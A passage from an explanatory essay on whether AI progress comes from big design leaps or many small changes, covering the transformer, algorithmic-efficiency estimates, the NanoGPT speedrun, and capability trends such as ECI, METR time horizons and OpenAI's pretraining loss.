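| Attention | Gives more weight to the relevant words of the original | Recurrent translation systems, 2014 |
| Self-attention | Relates words in the same text to each other | Systems for reading and comparing sentences, 2016 |
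| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train | Image recognition, 2015 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Recurrent networks, 2016 |
| Position codes | Tell the network where each word is | Convolutional translation systems, 2017, which learned their codes (the transformer's were fixed) |

Even the central formula was nearly all old. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of other words, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

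$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, softmax turns scores into weights, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They noted that this calculation differed from an existing kind of attention only in the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which stops the scores from getting so large that learning slows down. They also ran several attention calculations side by side in each layer. With only one per layer, the system scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

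Earlier translation systems added attention to a recurrent network, which has to finish one word before it starts the next, or to a convolutional network, which looks at short stretches of text. The transformer's boldest change was to remove both kinds of network and rely on attention to move information between words. In training, a transformer can therefore process all the words of a text at once. This suits modern chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel.

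The smaller of the two main Transformer models scored 27.3 BLEU when translating English into German, against about 25.2 for a leading convolutional system, and used about a third as much training compute. The Transformer's advantage over recurrent designs also grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the LSTM. A design made almost entirely of known parts produced one of the largest measured gains in the field.

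### Search and learning in AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined two older methods, Monte Carlo tree search and deep neural networks. Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search for about a decade. It explores possible sequences of moves and spends more time on those that seem to lead to wins. But Go has far too many sequences to explore them all, and programs that relied on search alone had only reached the level of strong amateurs. Deep neural networks could learn to recognise good positions but couldn't look ahead.

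*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that combined the two. One network, which had learned from 30 million positions in human games, suggested moves worth exploring. A second estimated who was likely to win from a given position, so the search didn't have to follow every line to the end. The program averaged this estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. The version that used both the estimate and the simulation won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

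Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, shows how much search and learning add to each other. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. Search had also improved the network itself, which learned by imitating the moves that the search chose. The two combined so well because each did something the other couldn't. Methods don't usually combine this well. When researchers combine improvements to a language model, the total gain is often smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

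### Mixing attention with recurrence

Attention has a weakness that recurrent networks don't share. A transformer that is writing text has to store a key and a value for every earlier word, so long texts need a lot of memory and each new word takes more work. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead. So does a state-space layer, a related design that updates its summary $h$ with each new word $x_t$:

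$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

$A_t$ controls how much of the old summary remains, and $B_t$ controls how much of the new word goes in. The computation per word stays the same however long the text is, but the summary loses details. Hybrid models are meant to get the benefits of both approaches by using a few attention layers among many recurrent or state-space ones.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 8 billion weights trained on the same data. A pure state-space model did well on many tasks but had trouble copying from its input, such as looking up a number in a long phone book. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers were attention layers beat an ordinary transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The researchers predicted that the hybrid could generate text up to eight times as fast as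 the transformer.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported similar results in *Kimi Linear* (2025). Its hybrid has three recurrent-style layers for each layer of full attention. Since only a quarter of the layers store every word, the memory for earlier text falls by up to 75%. On texts of a million tokens, the hybrid ran up to six times as fast. This makes the model much cheaper to run, but the compute-equivalent gain in training was small, at about 1.16. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, has the same three-to-one ratio.

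Another Chinese company, MiniMax, released a large hybrid model in January 2025 but went back to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said that hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but larger hybrids were worse at complex, multi-step reasoning. Both kinds of layer were well understood by then, but the problem with combining them appeared only after expensive tests.

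### Is it all rearrangement?

After debating Yudkowsky about sudden advances in AI, Hanson listed his reasons in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky* for thinking that powerful new insights into the design of minds are rare. One was the "usual lore" among older AI researchers that proposed new architectures are almost always rearrangements of older ones. He also credited AI's recent successes mostly to cheaper hardware and the integration of many small contributions, and only a little to new architecture.

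This testimony is secondhand, and researchers who know the field's history can find a precedent for almost anything. But the transformer fits the description well, and so do AlphaGo and the hybrids. If Hanson means that new architectures usually build on earlier work, the record supports him.

Designs that recombine existing parts can still bring large gains. The hybrids improve training only modestly, but the transformer is also a rearrangement, and its gain is very large. The age of the parts is a poor guide to how well they will work together. Hanson's other point, about hardware, is stronger. The transformer's advantage depends on chips that do many calculations at once, so the design would have been much less useful on the computers of the 1990s.

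The parts of the next paradigm may already be published, as nearly all of the transformer's were by early 2017. But a forecaster with a list of them still wouldn't know which combination will work or when somebody will try it.

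## How much of AI's efficiency gain came from small changes?

The transformer was one of many improvements to language models in the 2010s and early 2020s. Most of the others were much smaller, such as a better optimizer or a new way to mark word order. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that by 2023 the combined effect of better methods was equivalent to using 22,000 times more training compute.

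### The 22,000-fold estimate

They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few bodies of text. For each model they noted the loss, the number of weights $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the publication year $Y$. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

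$Y_0$ is a reference year, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The important ones are $a$ and $b$. They make a newer model behave like an older one with more weights and more data, so they measure how fast methods improved.

Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They got the 22,000-fold figure by extending this trend from 2014 to 2023, which they called naive. They did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so added compute contributed more than better methods did.

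The formula can't show whether progress came in large or small steps, because it assumes smooth growth. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated that it improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That would be about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so other changes would account for most of it.

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objected that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods in any one year. But developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. A fit to published results may therefore attribute gains from better methods to larger training runs, or the reverse. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, $\beta$ is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues'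 fit gave about 0.04. If this selection effect explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

Since the rate compounds over the years, cutting it ninefold would reduce 22,000 to about 3. That is hard to believe, because the transformer alone beats the LSTM by more than a factor of 3 in direct comparisons. Whitfill presented the ninefold figure only as a first pass and showed that the bias could also make progress look too slow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year.

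### Testing the changes one by one

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the methods. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and swapped its components, a method known as an ablation study.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
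| Rotary position codes instead of the original transformer's | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of weight adjustments | under 1.05 |

Together, these changes improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components to older versions. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, to include the gain from the switch from LSTM to transformer. The product of all the separate gains was then 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

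They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the parts around it, so this test would overstate how much better the modern engine is. Similarly, removing one component from a well-adjusted model lowers its performance by more than adding that component originally raised it.

The 7.9 therefore includes the leap from the LSTM, and the small changes made up only about 14% of it on a logarithmic scale. That share depends on the method of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues took the 1.33 and the 7.9 from curves fitted to many training runs. When they compared individual runs instead, the small changes gave 2.7 and the total was 5.9, so their share was more than half on the same scale. Experiments at this size don't settle whether the leap or the small changes mattered more.

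### Why the transformer's advantage grows

The answer is clearer for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, and recorded how the loss fell as they used more compute $C$. About 1.9 of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model can remove it. The rest followed a power law:

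$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the LSTM needs:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067-1} \approx C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold at roughly $10^{15}$ operations, which extrapolates to about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the small changes as the same at every scale.

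They found a second scale-dependent improvement in how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more data. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of data, so a developer with a fixed budget can only increase one by reducing the other. Under Kaplan scaling, a rule OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times more compute meant about 5.4 times more weights but only 1.9 times more data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow by about 3.2 times, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at moderate budgets, but Kaplan scaling wastes more compute as budgets grow.

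Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a 2023 compute budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations and could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. Successive gains multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit among them is by their logarithms, which add.

| Source | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with the older balance | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
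| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to the paper's figure of 88%, but only 72% clearly came from a large change of design. The second row, the change in balance, alters two numbers in the training plan and leaves the design as it was. It is a small change whose value grows with scale. The balance figure is also the less certain of the two, because nobody knows how closely developers followed either rule.

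### A leap and a growing budget

The transformer would have improved efficiency much less if compute budgets had stayed small. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the two cases using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which followed the trend to 2025. With developers' actual compute budgets, the total efficiency gain was 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and nearly all of it would still have come from the transformer. On a logarithmic scale, half of the progress needed larger budgets as well as better methods.

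Larger budgets also make a leap easier to find. The first version of a new design is usually clumsy, but it has to beat an old design that researchers have spent years tuning. Forethought argues that if the transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, even a terrible implementation would obviously beat the LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of the 1,000 a good one would achieve.

Growing compute can look like a steady stream of inventions when efficiency is measured against an older design. If developers keep the same transformer design but train it with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, would improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary transformer, their advantage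 would stay at a factor of two.

A yearly rate of "algorithmic progress" means little unless its author names the baseline. A high rate measured against an old design may mostly reflect continuing gains from one past leap, and it doesn't show whether researchers are finding new improvements to today's models.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition provides a second record, with a date and a training time for every step. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors may change almost anything except the text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

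The effort started from a 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That is a 31-fold speed-up in under two years. People set almost all of the records, although an AI agent shares credit for four of the later ones.

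| Records | Training time, in minutes | Average speed-up per record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 45 to 7.2 | 20% |
| 12 to 21 | 7.2 to 2.93 | 9% |
| 22 to 77 | 3.00 to 1.43 | about 1.3% |

The last row starts at a slightly higher time because the timing rules changed. Progress was also uneven over time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds.

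The early records look a lot like the steps in Orr's model of adaptation. Jordan's list gives the time for each of the first 21 records, which gives 20 improvements to compare. The median speed-up was about 9%. The four largest improvements, a fifth of the steps, account for half of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale, almost exactly the share expected from an exponential distribution. The largest step contributed 14% of that total. It combined four changes, including a new activation function and a new way to set some of the initial weights, so the individual gains were smaller.

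Few of these changes were deep ideas. A METR researcher, with help from an AI model, sorted the records by how obvious the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total 31-fold speed-up, or 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. One of the largest gains, record 12, came mostly from adopting a newly released software library for attention. The only clear breakthrough was record 3, an optimizer called Muon, which made training 26% faster. Developers have since used it to train large models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

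Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries produced a 6.7-fold gain, compared with 3.0-fold for adapted techniques and 1.6-fold for ideas invented in the speedrun. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research. Original ideas became more common later, accounting for a third of the records after the first 20.

Small changes account for 12% of the gain in one record and about 89% in the other. The figures differ mainly because the speedrun started in 2024 with a transformer, after the leap had happened. Its rules also favour small changes. They allow a completely new design, but it would have to win immediately, on a small model, in a run of a few minutes. A design whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, could easily lose.

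Speedrun gains don't seem to grow with scale. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach found similar gains in the competition's small and medium versions, though they were slightly larger in the small one. When Jordan tested an October 2024 version on a model with 1.5 billion weights, training was 2.5 times cheaper than the baseline. On the small model, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. Some of the tricks evidently suit only small models, and Jordan expects that several do.

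### How far can the extrapolation be trusted?

The transformer's 72% share depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, whose largest training runs used less than $10^{18}$ operations. The 2023 budget is more than 10,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at $10^{16}$ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent improvements still made up most of it, so the ranking of causes is much more certain than the total.

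The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and comparatively little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate and improved the model considerably by removing an old safeguard against overfitting, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow its gap with the transformer. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, for example, until a 2025 study found settings that made it work nearly as well.

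Correcting other possible errors would attribute more of the gain to the smaller changes. The exponents of the modern and retro transformers differ by only 0.004, but if that difference is real, the gain from the small changes would roughly double between $10^{15}$ operations and the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues may also have undervalued mixture-of-experts designs. They assumed a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations and another that found 20 at $10^{20}$. In both, the gain grew with compute. A mixture-of-experts model is still a transformer, so the design would be another fairly modest change that becomes very valuable at scale.

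### Data and post-training

Both records leave out better training data, which may be the largest source of small improvements. Ho gives a reason to suspect this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, his best guess with post-training included, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, a gain that is hard to explain by its design.

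Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a September 2026 experiment that separated the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. The researchers took a public model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over the six years, which is less than the 44 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

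Most of the data work was better filtering and extraction of text from web pages. Developers can test such changes separately on small models, so this work is a clear example of the incremental path. But the experiment begins two years after the transformer, so it can't compare the gains from data work with those from the transformer itself. It also used small models, which may benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text.

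Gundlach is more sceptical about the data, pointing out that GPT-2 was probably trained many times on a small collection of text, while newer models are usually trained once on a larger one. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from using data better. He puts the effect of data quality, with the amount fixed, at a factor of around 2 to 4. On either account, the improvement came without a new paradigm.

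Estimates of the yearly gain rise as researchers let more things vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress in capabilities instead of loss, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also included post-training.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models with better recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
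| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Small models with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining with growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capabilities, measured against two families of models | 4 to 5 |
| MIRI | Capabilities including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

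The highest figures need the most caution. MIRI's method is to find the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. That model may have learned from the outputs of a larger one, whose compute usually isn't counted. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Learning from a larger model reduces the compute needed to catch up with the best models, but doesn't improve the best models.

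Still, post-training is a serious omission. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in compute. Nobody has yet worked out how much of that gain came from the basic idea and how much from the many refinements that made it work.

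### What the companies don't publish

All of these studies rely on published methods. Leading companies usually treat their pretraining results as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Small improvements are especially easy to keep private, and a company can use a better data filter for years without anyone outside noticing. Gundlach and colleagues, whose total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues', suggest that many small changes missing from their study could explain part of the difference.

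Some of the gain may also have come from a large change that was kept secret. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that the company attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. "Long-term research" could mean a major design change or hundreds of small ones.

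## Have AI capabilities risen smoothly or in jumps?

A company can hide its methods, but once it sells a model, anyone can test it. If a large change of design made the model much better, its scores should stand well above the earlier trend. Researchers usually measure such a jump in years. They fit a line to the earlier results, work out when that line would have reached the new result, and count how early the new result arrived. If the earlier trend is $y = a + bt$ and a result $y_1$ arrives at time $t_1$, then

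$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{y_1 - a}{b} - t_1$$

For a measure that grows by a steady percentage, they fit the line to its logarithm.

### Jumps in older technologies

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts applied this method to nearly 40 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. Its researchers collected suggested examples of sudden progress and looked for measures with enough earlier data to test them, so their sample probably contains more jumps than a random one would.

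Ten events clearly put a measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend. Another 53 caused smaller or less certain jumps.

| What changed | Events more than 100 years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Someone built a much larger structure or ship | Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the steamship Great Eastern (1858), George Washington Bridge (1931) |
| Messages, people or weapons crossed the Atlantic faster | Telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), first non-stop flight (1919), first intercontinental ballistic missile (1958) |
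| A projectile went much higher | Paris Gun (1918) |
| Physicists used a new process or material | Nuclear weapons (1945), a superconductor that works at much warmer temperatures (1987) |

Several of these jumps happened when a new kind of technology took over a job, as when the telegraph replaced ships for carrying messages. But a huge jump doesn't always need a new principle. The Great Eastern was still a steamship, only far bigger than any before it. A huge jump isn't always profitable either. The ship lost money carrying passengers and ended up laying the 1866 telegraph cable.

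The size of a jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts put nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI has no measure as simple as the height of a building. A test that is hard for one generation of models is often easy for the next, so no single test covers many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests on one scale. It assumes that a model of ability $\theta$ succeeds on a test of difficulty $b$ with probability

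$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The calculation finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the known scores, even though few models have taken every test. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. One of those first models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, up from a record of 130.0 set twelve weeks earlier. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months, so o1-mini arrived ten to eleven months earlier than that pace implied.

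That answer depends heavily on the choice of trend. A line through only the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year, which would put o1-mini about three years ahead of the trend. Either way, the jump is tiny compared with those in the AI Impacts study, although AI changes far more in a year than bridges do.

Later records rose more evenly. Through June 2026, none came more than about two months earlier than expected from the previous record and the 14-point trend. Claude Fable 5 held the record that June with a score of 162.5.

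How straight the line looks depends partly on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI points to IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a straight line into an accelerating one without changing the order of the models.

### Time horizons

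METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task would take a skilled person. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates this time for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), it was 4 hours and 50 minutes of human work, regardless of how long the model itself took.

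*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several leading models. The last column is calculated from the dates and the rounded figures.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
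| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months. In 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. On the revised set, the horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every four months.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that AI progress sped up in 2025, but without very large jumps. The doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had previously seen a reasonable case for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning.

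The newest figures are much less certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. After GPT-5, the horizon took about eight months to double if the true figure is 5 hours, and about six weeks if it is 66. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The problem persists, according to a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

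High scores also don't carry over fully to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks with answers a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that on real research tasks at the company that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is rapid improvement, but from a much lower level than METR's tests suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

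### Testing for acceleration

People can easily mistake noise in a chart for a bend in the trend. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fits each curve to the early data, checks how well the curve predicts the next six months, then adds another result and repeats the test. A curve that bends only to fit past noise predicts new results poorly.

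The analysis used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress on the first three had clearly sped up. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test can't show whether progress sped up once or accelerated continuously.

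WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration. Still, the result suggests that reasoning training helped most on the kinds of tasks developers focused on. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

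The date when progress sped up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in ECI from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons from October 2024. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the estimate is imprecise or something other than reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later. If so, one new method caused both accelerations, a year or more apart, and someone who tracked only the industry's best score could have attributed them to two separate discoveries.

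### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, begins to fall faster at a different date. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to the figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and the best fit put the change in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards.

At the newer rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the older rate. By the measure AI Impacts used, that puts OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its earlier trend. But this progress came over several models, so the record looks more like a sharp increase in the rate of improvement than a single jump.

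Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss needs a larger increase in compute. Something else must have changed, or compute must have grown unusually fast. OpenAI mainly credits research and compute, but Pachocki adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute in quick succession. gw bases this partly on OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steepest part of the curve comes from many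 small changes that reached the models late. gw doesn't claim to know this, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

The measurement may also be at fault. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict. That could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look greater, but it couldn't have caused the drop in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, about as low as the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

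Loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of ECI.

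| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored well below o3. The loss alone would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models, the largest change in method of those years.

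### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

A test's total score can rise smoothly even when each skill arrives in a jump. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a model goes from always failing a task to always passing it in a single update. If developers solve two tasks a month this way, the total score rises by 24 points a year in almost a straight line.

Random timing has little effect on how much progress varies from year to year if there are enough improvements. If a field produces an average of 400 equal improvements a year, arriving independently, the yearly total typically varies by about 20, or 5%. With an average of only four large ones, it varies by two, or 50%. If the sizes follow the exponential distribution from Orr's simulations, the yearly gain varies by about 7% in the first case and 71% in the second. A smooth curve is therefore some evidence that a few large advances didn't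 produce most of the gain, if each advance takes effect all at once.

Large advances often don't show up as jumps in scores. Suppose the best ECI score is 130 and rises by 6 points a year. A developer then finds a training method that adds nothing on the first day but raises the rate to 14 points a year. After three months, the best score is 133.5 instead of 131.5. That difference would be hard to see, because the uncertainty on a single model's score is often around three points either way. After a year, the difference is 8 points, and the chart shows in retrospect that the trend became steeper when the method was introduced.

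Reasoning training improved models partly because developers could scale it up quickly. They first used little compute for it compared with pretraining, so they could multiply that amount several times, with some gain each time. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this could explain the faster growth in METR's measure. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, its share can no longer rise this way, and its compute can grow only as fast as the total. Growth in the measure would then return to its earlier rate, leaving the measure less than a year ahead of its old trend.

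A model can also improve smoothly by one measure and still become useful for a task suddenly. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole proof about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Pachocki describes something similar at OpenAI, where researchers had been giving models open mathematics problems for more than a year. He says the groundbreaking results began when they switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Zvi accepts the account but doubts it shows that the lower loss was the cause, since many other things were improving at the same time.

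### Progress that the curves miss

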